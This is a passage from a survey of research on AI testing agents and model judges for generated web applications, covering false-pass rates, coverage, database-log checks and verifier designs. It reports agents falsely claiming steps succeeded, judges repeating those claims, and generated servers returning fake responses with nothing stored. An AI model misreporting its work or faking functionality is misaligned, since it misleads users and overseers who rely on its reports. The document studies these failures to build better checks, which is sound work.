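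Other agents tend to blame the application. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tester running on Qwen3.5 that could see the element it needed in a text description of the page, but wrote an invalid reference to it. The tester could not click the element and marked the application as failed. Gao and colleagues' agents tended to treat an obstacle as their own problem because they were trying to finish a task, whereas a tester that has to return a verdict can report the same obstacle as a fail.

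An agent can also make a navigation error without noticing, and then judge the wrong screen. Bardet, Zermache and colleagues (2026), in *Specializing LLM Agents for Natural Language GUI Test Execution*, had a larger model repeat each navigation step of a test and corrected the screen whenever the two results differed. Without this correction, the measured abilities of the smaller models differed by up to 44%. An agent on the wrong page could easily find a message that matches the expected result and report a false pass. The experiment had no planted defects, so it does not show how often this happens.

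### No false passes in twenty checks

The lowest false-pass figure comes from a small test by Liang and colleagues, who built a system that writes applications and repairs them when tests fail. Before using the system's testing agent, they checked it on ten tiny applications, each with a correct version and a broken version that had one visible defect. For example, the broken to-do list had no "Add" button, and the broken calculator subtracted instead of adding. The agent ran two test cases on every version, 40 checks in all.

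The agent correctly gave a fail verdict in all 20 checks of the broken versions, and it passed 15 of the 20 checks of the correct ones. Three of the five false fails came from faulty references to elements. The calculator's button showed a plus sign, but the test said to click the add button, so the agent searched for the word "Add", found nothing and ran out of time. In the other two, the agent was too strict, for instance when a registration form confirmed success in different words from those in the test.

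Liang and colleagues conclude that the agent catches 100% of real defects. Twenty checks cannot support so strong a claim. If the true false-pass rate is f and the checks are independent, the chance of seeing no false passes in 20 checks is (1 − f)²⁰. With a rate of 13.9%,

(1 − 0.139)²⁰ = 0.861²⁰ ≈ 0.05

An agent that passed nearly 14% of broken features would therefore still catch every planted defect one time in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out only false-pass rates above about 14%.

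The checks were probably not independent either, since two test cases on one calculator exercised the same broken addition. If the 20 checks carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the upper limit on the false-pass rate rises to about 26%. The 19% rate derived from Li and colleagues' labelled cases would fall below that limit, although 20 independent checks would have made it unlikely. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent checks without a false pass.

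The defects were also easy to detect. A missing button or a total computed by subtracting instead of adding is much more obvious than a wrong name in an activity log, so even a much larger test of this kind would provide little evidence about subtle bugs. The agent's strictness also helped its results, because an agent that failed everything would have had the same perfect record on the broken versions.

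## Measurements of what the tests leave unexamined

A testing agent that recognised every defect it encountered would still miss faults that no test checks for. Coverage measurements show how much of the software a set of tests leaves unexamined, where such faults could remain.

### Three kinds of coverage

Coverage is the share of an application that the tests exercise. Researchers measure it against three different totals:

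- Requirement coverage is the share of the things the application should do that have at least one check.
- Screen or state coverage is the share of its screens, or of conditions such as "a cart with one item", that the agent reaches.
- Code coverage is the share of the program that runs during the tests.

Function coverage counts a function as covered once it has run. Branch coverage is stricter because it counts each outcome of every decision in the code. For example, a tester has to submit both a valid and an invalid form to cover the code that tells them apart. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (2026) uses branch coverage to compare testing tools on six open-source applications.

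A perfect pass rate on a short list leaves a wide range of possibilities open. Suppose a checklist covers a share c of the requirements, everything on it works, and the agent makes no mistakes. If u is the share of the unlisted requirements that work, the share of all requirements that work is

c + (1 − c) × u

If the tests cover 60% of the requirements and all of them pass, the software could meet anywhere from 60% to 100% of its requirements. The passes are evidence about the unlisted requirements only if those resemble the listed ones. Often they don't, because obvious features are easier to list than unstated rules.

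Each kind of coverage can also be high when the application is broken. Code coverage is measured against the existing code, so a feature that the code-generation system never wrote cannot lower it. An agent can reach the right screen and still miss a fault there. In GUITAR-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code reached 94.7% of the planted defects but reported only 72.6%. Requirement coverage is reliable only if the list of requirements is complete and accurate.

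Counting states is also difficult because nobody knows in advance how many states a generated application has. *WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark of generated web pages that run without a server, derives the states from the requirements. For each of its 442 tasks, a graph lists the states a user should be able to reach and the transitions between them. Apart from the starting state, a state counts as reached only if a transition into it passes, so a missing feature lowers the score. The graphs also include requirements that users rarely state, such as a count falling after a deletion. GPT-5.5, the best of 14 models, passed 65.6% of the transitions.

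To test this method of evaluation, the researchers introduced 25 state-related defects into working pages. The graphs revealed 16 and missed 9. Checks in the style of WebGen-Bench, which cover one action and its result, revealed 8 under a broad criterion and 1 under a strict one. Twenty-five defects are too few for a precise comparison, but the graphs' advantage is plausible because a check that confirms an item has gone from a list may not cover the total.

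### Agents that write their own checklists

People who ask an AI system for a website rarely have test cases ready. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents test when they have to write the checklist themselves.

Lovable built 100 applications from short instructions. Annotators wrote a checklist for each one, tested every item by hand and recorded whether it passed. If an application had fewer than three defects, they asked Lovable for more features or changed the instruction until it had at least three.

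Of the 1,750 checklist items, 448 failed. Functionality items test the main tasks, such as booking a meeting room. Constraint items test rules that the instruction may not mention, such as refusing a second booking of the same room for an overlapping time. The remaining items cover feedback to the user and page content. Constraint items failed most often, at 32%, compared with 24% for functionality items.

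The agents worked in two stages. In the first, a model wrote up to 20 checks from the instruction, without seeing the application. In the second, the same model operated the application and marked each check as a pass or a fail, using the page's underlying structure instead of screenshots. Another model then matched these checks with the annotators' items. An item with no match counts as a pass, so a defect the agent never tested for counts as missed, just like one it tested for and misjudged.

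The ten models covered between 60% and 66% of the annotators' items. They covered 76% to 83% of the functionality items but only 40% to 54% of the constraints. On a sample of 20 applications, three of the models wrote about as many checks as the annotators (18 to 20 per application, compared with about 18). The limit of 20 checks may have excluded some useful ones, but the models also chose different things to check than the annotators did.

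These figures depend heavily on the reference list. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), the tests generated by Liang and colleagues' system cover 575 of WebGen-Bench's 647 test cases, or 88.9%. They miss only compound criteria that could not be derived from the high-level requirements. Kong and colleagues told their annotators to look for unstated rules as well, which makes their lists harder to match.

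Incomplete lists and wrong verdicts made the agents poor at finding defects. GPT-5.1 did best, finding 33.3% of the defects, but only 25.8% of its reports were correct. The other nine models found between 15% and 25%. To separate the effect of incomplete lists from that of wrong verdicts, Kong and colleagues then gave four of the models the annotators' checklist. The table shows the results for two of these models.

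| | Annotators' items on the agent's own list | Defects found with its own list | Defects found with the annotators' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, functionality | 81.0% | 23.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, constraints | 47.7% | 20.3% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.1, functionality | 76.4% | 42.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.1, constraints | 51.2% | 27.5% | 76.5% |

The agents left out about half of the constraints when they wrote their own lists, although constraints were the requirements they tested best when given the annotators' list. This fits the fact that a single counterexample disproves a universal requirement. Once the rule against double booking is on the list, an agent can prove that the site breaks it by getting one double booking accepted.

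When the agents worked from their own lists of constraints, they found even fewer violations than the lists' coverage suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed 48% of the constraints, but with its own list it found only 28% as many violations as with the annotators' list. For GPT-5.1, the two figures are 51% and 36%. For functionality, they are closer, at 81% and 72% for Claude and 76% and 77% for GPT-5.1. Perhaps the testing model tends to miss the same rules as the system that built the application, which would make the violated constraints the most likely to be missing from its list. Its checks may also have been vaguer than the annotators'.

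Even with a complete list, the agents missed many defects. GPT-5.1 passed about 37% of the broken items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 53%, compared with false-pass rates of 17% and 20% for AppEvalPilot's first runs on labelled cases. One likely reason is that the agents did little testing per item. With its own list, GPT-5.1 made only 23 browser calls per application, which is little more than one per check if the list was close to the limit. But making more calls did not reliably help, since GPT-5.2 made 62 and found fewer defects. Kong and colleagues also report that the agents tended to pass an item when nothing on the page clearly contradicted it.

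These models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably find more. They are less certain to identify the missing constraints, because a model can get much better at operating a website without getting better at inferring requirements the site's owner forgot to mention.

### Steering by the code that has not run

Unexecuted code is another sign of what a tester has missed. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to guide an agent through generated applications. The benchmark has 369 requests from real users, and 17 models each built an application for every request.

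Before testing, software adds a counter to every JavaScript statement in the application. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to act as a software tester, then explores the application for up to 100 steps. The agent never receives the source code. If three actions in a row run no new statements, a second model reads the code that has not yet run and suggests in ordinary language what to try next. For example, if the code for handling an empty search has not run, the second model could suggest submitting an empty search.

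Each request also has a list of acceptance criteria, 5,088 in all, which Liu and colleagues withhold from the exploring agent. They argue that an agent with a checklist tests only what is on it, and that a check may fail because the agent could not find or operate a feature. After the exploration, a separate judging agent searches the recorded pages and actions for evidence and decides whether the application meets each criterion.

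This approach gives the explorer more freedom, but an explorer with no information that double bookings matter may never book the same room twice, and the judge must still answer yes or no. Hints from the code help if the application contains a routine for refusing the second booking, because that routine will be listed as unexecuted. They cannot reveal that the routine is missing. Coverage guidance therefore works best for features that exist, whereas the constraints in WebTestBench often fail because nobody wrote the code to enforce them.

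Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the hints on 360 applications that Claude Opus 5 had built:

| | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Median function coverage | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| Applications below 90% | 139 | 99 |
| Applications at 100% | 38 | 52 |
| Applications below 70% | 17 | 15 |

The agent already ran most functions without help, so the hints had little room to improve the median. They mostly raised coverage for applications in the middle of the range. When the researchers inspected applications with coverage below 70%, they typically found a defect that stopped the agent from going further, such as an entry page that immediately reported an error. High coverage is much less informative, because a function that calculates the wrong total still counts as covered once it has run.

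Liu and colleagues report only coverage for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the extra exploration changed any scores. When they kept the same recordings but replaced the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7 out of 100, although the models' overall ranking barely changed. Even with thorough exploration, then, how high the scores are still depends on how the judge model interprets the evidence.

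The benchmark covers only the front end, the part of an application that runs in the user's browser. It leaves out the back end (the server program that receives requests) and the database where that program keeps its records.

### What the screen cannot show

An application can look finished while the parts behind the screen are missing. A page may hold new data only in memory and lose it when the user reloads. A form may display a confirmation although no record exists. In both cases, the screen is correct when a short test checks it.

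Hard-coded results are harder to notice because they remain on the screen after a reload. A dashboard might show the same sample figures whatever the user enters. Teoh and colleagues found related faults when they tried WebTestPilot on a China Mobile platform for building business software. Five of the eight bugs it found concerned data, including a "Warehouse" menu whose options did not match the available warehouses. The researchers say PinATA would catch these faults only if the test explicitly specified the data.

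Missing access checks can be invisible to an ordinary user. A site may hide the "Delete" button from people who should not use it, while the server still carries out deletion requests from anyone who sends them directly. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting such faults in source code, distinguishes two forms. In one, the server performs no permission check. In the other, the server does not check whether a user who supplies the identifier of someone else's record is allowed to access that record. Both are hard to detect automatically because each application has its own rules about who may do what.

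Access control faults are common in generated software. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examines applications that people built by describing them to an AI system. Broken access control was the largest class of vulnerability, with 339 cases (28.58% of the total), and affected 64% of the applications. To find most of these faults, a GUI testing agent needs a second account and information about which of the first user's records the second user should not be able to open.

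Some failures occur only when two people act at once. If two users request the last free room at the same moment, the server may check availability for both requests before it records either booking, and then accept both. One agent working in one browser cannot create that situation. Kong and colleagues excluded complex real-time applications with several users from WebTestBench because they change faster than current agents can follow, so the detection rates above do not cover them.

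### The same systems on three layers

The benchmark in *FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 101 instructions and 647 test cases of WebGen-Bench and adds 604 tests of the back end and 389 of the database. Zimu Lu led the work on both benchmarks.

For a front-end test, a GUI testing agent operates the website as before, using a newer model, Qwen3-VL-235B. The benchmark also collects the database's log of operations during the test. Afterwards the agent reads this log and decides whether it contains the operations the task needed, such as an insertion after a form submission. A YES or PARTIAL verdict counts only if the log passes. Tasks that need no database, such as checking a colour, pass this step automatically.

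For a back-end test, a coding agent sends requests directly to the server and judges the replies. The log goes through the same check. For a database test, a model receives the column names and first five rows of every table and decides whether they contain the required kind of data.

The table below gives the scores for six code-generation systems, all running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The researchers built one of them, FullStack-Dev. They explicitly told the other five to store all dynamic data in a database, because by default those systems tend to build only the front end.

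| | Front end | Front end, log checked | Back end | Back end, log checked | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullStack-Dev | 67.8% | 64.7% | 83.4% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| WebGen-Agent | 61.4% | 56.0% | 67.2% | 39.6% | 62.0% |
| OpenHands | 45.1% | 40.4% | 64.9% | 35.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen-Code | 39.9% | 36.2% | 59.3% | 25.8% | 68.4% |
| TDDev | 23.3% | 21.8% | 41.2% | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Bolt.diy | 22.8% | 20.3% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 13.6% |

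FullStack-Dev leads WebGen-Agent by 6.4 percentage points when judged from the screen alone, and by 38.2 points on the back end when the logs are checked. OpenHands trails WebGen-Agent by 16.3 points on the front end but leads it by 10.5 points on the database. A single "functionality" score could not represent the front end, back end and database together.

The log check removes 41% to 74% of the existing systems' back-end credit. In these cases the server's reply looked right, but the log did not show the database activity that the task needed. In a sample of failures that the researchers inspected, 34.3% of the back-end errors were fake responses of this sort, and 46.7% of the database errors involved an empty database.

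On the front end, the same check removes only 5% to 11% of the credit. This does not show that the front ends had fewer faked features, because many of WebGen-Bench's test cases concern appearance, navigation or the display of existing content, and these may need no database activity.

The front-end figures also show how much a weak expected result adds to the false-pass rate. If the agent reads every screen correctly and the log check is always right, 5.4 of the 44.0 points that fail the stricter test for WebGen-Agent would have passed on the screen, a false-pass rate of about 12%. The same calculation gives about 2% for TDDev, since most of its broken features already fail visibly. These false passes therefore become more likely as a system gets better at making its applications look right.

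The researchers also had four student volunteers check 200 verdicts on each layer. The volunteers accepted 90.5% of the front-end verdicts, 94.0% of the back-end verdicts and 97.5% of the database verdicts. However, the researchers told them to judge front-end verdicts by whether the recorded evidence supported them, regardless of the website's true state. The volunteers could therefore accept a verdict from an agent that had tested too little.

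The log check looks only for the right kind of operation, so an application that inserts a booking with the wrong date would probably pass. *LiveUIBench* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check in 27 tasks that follow one record through creation, revision and reopening. The software looks up the record by its identifier and compares its fields with the request, so it can distinguish a changed priority from a message announcing the change, and an edit of the original from a new copy. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues point out that information found again after reopening has persisted but may still be wrong.

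Their main results also show that passing individual checks is weak evidence that a whole task succeeded. In each of the 500 tasks, an AI agent creates an application and then carries out its actions. The best model, Grok 4.6, passed 76.6% of the checks but passed every check in only 19.6% of the tasks.

### Verifiers that go back and look

A verifier does not have to rely on the screens that the first agent happened to record. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, distinguish the surface state, which screenshots show, from the latent state, which includes files, settings and background processes. Their verifier decides whether another agent has completed a task on a computer or phone, and it looks for evidence in three stages:

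1. It reads a summary of the agent's actions and looks at the final screenshot. If these settle the matter, it stops.
2. If they don't, it looks at earlier screenshots from the recording.
3. If it is still unsure, it examines the computer itself by running commands, running short Python programs or operating the interface.

The researchers compared the new verifier with judges that only read the recording, with every judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 361 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had attempted, the new verifier agreed with human evaluators 92.9% of the time, against 84.7% for the best of the other judges. The published precision and recall imply that the new verifier passed about 12% of the failed attempts, while that judge passed about 25%. On attempts by a weaker agent, the new verifier again passed about half as many failures as the best of the other judges.

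Most of the benefit came from operating the interface. Measured against the benchmark's own test scripts, accuracy was 83.1% with all the tools, 82.0% without commands and Python, and 79.4% without the ability to operate the interface. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent has to buy a book. The verifier can check the order page for the book, which takes far fewer steps than buying it.

This is encouraging for GUI testing agents, which often have no access to the server. But Cui and colleagues used working software, where an order page reflects real orders. In a generated application, the order page may be as fake as the confirmation, so a tester needs evidence that would be hard for the application to produce without storing data.

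### A "save" button that stores nothing

Suppose a code-generation system has built a recipe website, and one requirement is that signed-in users can save recipes to their accounts. The testing agent enters a recipe called "Plum cake 7319" with 7 servings and clicks "Save". The table shows the verdicts a perfectly accurate agent would give four faulty versions of the site as the test case gets stricter with each row.

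| What the test requires | Shows a message, stores nothing | Keeps the recipe in the page's memory | Keeps it in the browser's storage | Stores it on the server with 4 servings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message says "Recipe saved" | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The recipe also appears under "My recipes" | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| It is still there after a reload | fail | fail | pass | pass |
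| It is there when the user signs in from another browser | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Every field matches what the agent typed | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The site that stores nothing passes a test that checks for a message. It could also have perfect coverage of all three kinds, because the saving requirement has a check, the agent can visit every screen, and the function behind the button runs when the agent clicks it. The test would catch the failure if the agent also opened "My recipes" and looked for the new entry.

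The test uses the odd title "Plum cake 7319" because nobody would have hard-coded it. If the test asked only for "a saved recipe", a page that always shows the same hard-coded recipes could pass.

An agent that only checks the list for the recipe will miss that a site keeps it only in the page's memory. Detecting this requires reloading the page, but WebVoyager's published actions include going back and not reloading. A benchmark built on WebVoyager may therefore have to change the harness as well as the test case.

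Signing in from another browser reveals when a site stores recipes only on the user's device. Whether that is a defect depends on the requirement. For a private notebook without accounts, browser storage might be enough, and this step would produce a false fail. In the last row, the agent must open the recipe and compare it with what it typed, which catches the wrong number of servings.

The complete test might take about a dozen actions, which leaves little room for mistakes under a limit of 15. It would be reasonable to reserve it for data that users would mind losing.

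A benchmark maker can check the strength of a test case by running it on deliberately faulty versions like these. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark of changes to existing websites, admits a task only if the reference solution passes every applicable check and plausible wrong solutions fail, including a control that looks convincing but has no working state behind it. A test that checks only for the message "Recipe saved" would not meet that condition.

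## Studies of models judging recorded runs

Even with a strong test case, a model must judge from what happened during the run whether the expected result occurred. Researchers have studied this step separately by recording agents' runs, labelling each one as a success or a failure, and asking models to judge the same recordings.

Nearly all of these recordings show agents doing everyday tasks on working websites and computers, such as buying the cheapest item in a shop, so only some of the findings apply to software testing. In both settings, the model passes a run if it judges that the run reached the required state, so evidence about why judges accept bad runs should transfer fairly well.

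Fail verdicts in these studies transfer poorly to tests of generated software. If an agent fails a task on a working website, the agent is at fault and the judge is right to fail the run. In a test of generated software, the same run may have missed a feature that works, and the correct verdict on the feature would be a pass. These studies don't measure how well a judge can tell an agent's mistake from a software defect. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) even removed recordings in which a website blocked the agent or the system froze, which are probably the ones most like tests of broken software.

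For recorded runs, the false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts.

### Agreement bias

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call models' tendency to approve an agent's flawed behaviour "agreement bias". They measured it on about 1,300 runs from two benchmarks. VisualWebArena has copies of shopping, classified-ads and forum websites, and the agent tested on it succeeded on 47% of the tasks. OSWorld simulates a desktop computer, and a different agent succeeded on 22% of its tasks. The researchers used the benchmarks' own checking scripts to determine whether each run had succeeded, after correcting errors in VisualWebArena's. The corrected scripts matched human labels on 98% of a separate set of runs.

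Each judge was given the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions, and answered success, partial success or failure. A partial success counted as a failure. The table shows results for five of the 14 model settings, first with ordinary judging and then with a remedy described below.

| Judge | Failed runs accepted | With the remedy | Successful runs accepted | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
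| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 49% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 46% | 92% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 86% | 85% |

In one typical error, the task was to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for the product, put the first result in the cart and stopped. It did not compare prices or check out, but the judge wrote reasoning that justified the run and accepted it.

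The usual ways of improving a model's answers did little to reduce false passes. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 53% of the failed runs. A majority vote over eight answers lowered this to 52%, criteria written for web tasks to 47%, and extended reasoning to 45%. Removing the "partial success" option raised the rate to 64%, apparently because the judge had been putting doubtful runs in that category. Benchmarks that allow only pass or fail may therefore get more false passes than those with a middle verdict, although a middle verdict helps less if it earns half credit.

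Newer models judge runs more accurately, but most of their errors are still wrong acceptances. Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested 27 models on 1,019 runs that people had labelled, and wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 11% of the failed runs, and 30% on a harder subset drawn mostly from runs the annotators had disagreed about.

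### Describing success before seeing the run

Andrade and colleagues' remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, splits the judging into two calls to the model. In the first call, the model receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually accomplish such a task. In the second, it receives that description along with the full run and gives its verdict. For the shopping task, the description mentions comparing prices, and the judge then detects that the agent never compared them.

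Separating the description of success from the verdict matters more than the description itself. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both in a single answer, after seeing the run, it still accepted 51% of the failed runs on VisualWebArena. Splitting the same instructions into two calls lowered this to 33%, and a dedicated prompt for the first call lowered it to 29%. A model that has already seen the run seems to describe success in a way that fits what the agent did.

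The remedy also makes judges reject more successful runs. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 84% of successful runs with the remedy, down from 90% without it. Still, s − f, the share of a true difference between two systems that appears in their scores, rose from 0.37 to 0.55.

In some of the lost passes, which the scripts had counted as successes, the agent bought the first result without comparing prices, and it happened to be the cheapest. The judge's objection is reasonable for an errand, but a software test often needs only one path to the goal, however the agent found it. A generated application may offer an unusual path, so a description of how people normally do the task could cause false fails. The remedy might also help testing agents less, because a test case already states an expected result before the run starts, which provides part of this protection.

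### Experts, model judges and fixed rules

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with experts and with the fixed rules that benchmarks use for scoring. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. A second annotator also labelled a subset of the runs, and the two annotators agreed 89.3% of the time.

All twelve judges had a precision below 70%, so more than three in ten of each judge's passes were false. The rules had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. For example, one rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

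The table gives success rates on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites. The judge, GPT-4o, reads the agent's reasoning and actions and a text version of the final page.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

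The judge overstated every agent's success rate and the rules understated it, but both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, even though the experts rated GPT-4o 9 points higher. The judge added 19 points to Qwen2.5-VL's score and only 8 to GPT-4o's. A constant bias would not have changed the order. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there were fewer than 100 tasks per agent.

The low precision makes the judge look less accurate than it is, because these agents failed most of their tasks. Combining the table with the judge's precision on WebArena (70.2%) gives a false-pass rate of about 23% of failed runs, and the judge recognised about 89% of the successful runs.

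The experts may have been lenient too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rechecked 30 of the runs the experts had labelled successful and rejected eight. In one rejected run, the task required an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent had opened one with a mobile screenshot.

### Trusting the agent's account

Many of the false passes in AgentRewardBench began with a false statement by the agent. One agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second item in the first row instead and wrote that this was the right one. The judge, which saw no screenshots, repeated the claim. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter but reported success, and the judge wrote that the agent had applied it.

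In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran six web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites and had people label every run. They then tested the judge that WebVoyager's developers had built to score their own agent, which reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the list of actions. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, this judge agreed with people on 78.7% of the runs. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to final answers that described things the agent had not done. Their own judge, WebJudge, ignores the final answer and agreed with people on 85.7% of the runs using the same model. The two judges also differ in other ways, so the final answer may not explain the whole gap.

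An experiment by Lù and colleagues gives a better idea of how much a judge relies on the agent's account. They gave a GPT-4o mini judge only the agent's reasoning and actions, without the final screenshot or the text of the final page. Its precision was 60.7%, only slightly below the 64.5% it reached when it also saw the screenshot.

In OSReward, removing the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Showing the judge different screenshots changed 5% to 7%, about as many as differed between two runs of the same judge. Sun, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the judges are lenient because they rely on the agent's account. This is probably only part of the explanation, because removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, so on balance the reasoning helped. Andrade and colleagues also found strong agreement bias in judges that never saw the agent's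 reasoning.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a verifier that labels each piece of evidence as asserted or attested. Asserted evidence includes the agent's message that it has finished and any screenshot from before the action in question. Attested evidence includes a later screenshot, a file or a database record. The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but it counts a requirement as met only with attested support. AppEvalPilot's final prompt, by contrast, treats the agent's report as ground truth.

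On tasks in an Android emulator, this verifier accepted 7.7% of the failed runs, compared with 15.4% for a plain model judge. On scientific software, it accepted 5.4%, compared with 24.8% for the plain judge. It rejected about 80% of the false reports of completion. However, it could also inspect the live machine, and it declined to decide on 18% to 30% of the runs. The researchers counted those undecided runs as fails. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference is due to the labelling rule alone.

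### Evidence the judge never sees

A judge can also go wrong because the decisive screen is missing from its input. Xue and colleagues compared a judge that receives only the last screenshot with the WebVoyager judge, which receives all of them. The first misses whatever happened earlier, and the second has to find one relevant screen among many. OpenAI's Operator, one of the agents tested, often produced more than 100 screenshots per task. Both judges agreed with human judgments much less often as Operator's runs got longer.

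WebJudge evaluates a run in three steps. It lists the task's requirements, rates every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and then judges the run from the requirements, the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions. Its agreement with people stayed fairly high even for runs of 80 steps.

Andrade and colleagues found the reverse on OSWorld, where judges were right on 71% of runs of up to 10 steps and 89% of those above 30. But only 2% of the long runs succeeded, so a judge that rejected all of them would have been right 98% of the time. The agent had usually strayed far from the task, for example by repeatedly opening irrelevant applications. Length seems to make judging harder when a long run could plausibly have succeeded, as Operator's often did.

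Even in a short GUI test of 15 steps, the WebVoyager agent can lose evidence before it gives its verdict, because it keeps only its three latest observations. If a confirmation appears at step 4 and the agent gives its verdict at step 10, it no longer has the screenshot and must rely on its own note about it, even though it ran the test itself.

The number of screenshots seems to matter mainly in difficult cases. In OSReward, where judges also read the full text record, varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no trend. Sun, Yu and colleagues found that more screenshots helped on the harder subset.

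A model judge may mark an item as correct when the evidence for it is missing. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a financial memo that they knew to be correct, but the software that prepared the memo had dropped its charts. The judge marked the chart items as correct even though it wrote that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". Once the judge could see charts, it caught an error in another memo, where a bar showed a gain instead of a loss. This is one example from document grading, but Kong and colleagues saw a similar tendency in testing agents.

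Human judges can also accept an answer because it sounds plausible. An annotator who worked for Rosset and colleagues accepted a list of the services at several parcel shops because the services sounded normal. The annotator later rechecked the screenshots and found that none of them showed those services.

A judge could instead report that the recording is inconclusive. VeriCUA marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. On 23% of the WebArena recordings, the unknowns left the whole task undecided, and VeriCUA then used a plain model judgement. WebGen-Bench's testing agent has no option to answer "unknown".

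### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues combined several of these lessons in a judge they call the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of scored criteria from the task alone. In earlier versions, a single model call wrote the criteria and scored the run against them, and the criteria drifted towards what the agent had done, much as in the single-call test by Andrade and colleagues.

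The scoring criteria must not overlap, so that the verifier deducts points for each mistake only once. In one task, the agent had to find the person with the longest last name among the members of two bands and report his net worth. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducted points for the wrong name but not for the net worth. The criteria must also come from the user's request. An earlier version required ticket information and web links that the user never mentioned.

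The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant screenshots for each. It scores the criteria once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots, and gives the screenshots priority where the two conflict. In a further pass, it checks for side effects, such as an item in the cart that the user did not request. Verifying one run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

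To test it, the researchers assembled CUAVerifierBench, which has 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. The table compares verdicts on whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

| Judge and model | Failed runs accepted, own experts | Successful runs rejected, own experts | Failed runs accepted, outside annotators | Successful runs rejected, outside annotators |
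|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The 1% is probably too optimistic, because the developers had refined the verifier over 32 rounds by comparing it with the labels on those same 140 runs. The 8% comes from runs they had not used to refine it. In both sets, the verifier rejected nearly a third of the successful runs, so it would understate the success rate of a good agent.

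Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the verifier's design rather than its newer model. Their own experts' labels support this better than the outside labels do. On the outside set, s − f is 0.28 for the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o, 0.54 for the same judge with GPT-5.2, and 0.61 for the Universal Verifier, so most of the gain came with the newer model.

The outside labels may also favour the verifier. Annotators first judged each run without help, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could revise their own judgement. They accepted many more runs at first, and the verifier rejected 62% of those. It rejected only 35% of the runs they accepted after revision, which is close to the 31% in the table. Annotators changed 34 verdicts on success, 31 of them from success to failure. Several of these changes corrected real oversights, but people may also defer to a confident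 explanation.

The two separate scores may be the most useful part of the design for software testing. The outcome score records whether the user got what they asked for. The process score records how well the agent worked, without blaming it for obstacles such as a login page or a sold-out product. In a test of a generated application, a failed outcome is little evidence of a defect unless the agent worked carefully. The study did not test this use, however, and process is harder to judge than outcome. The outside annotators agreed with each other less about process, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.36 to 0.45, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 for outcomes.

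### One model acting and judging

A model might be especially lenient with its own work. Andrade and colleagues had two Gemini models judge runs by different agents on VisualWebArena, in the ordinary way:

| Judge | Failed runs accepted, Gemini 2.5 Flash as agent | Failed runs accepted, GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 58% |

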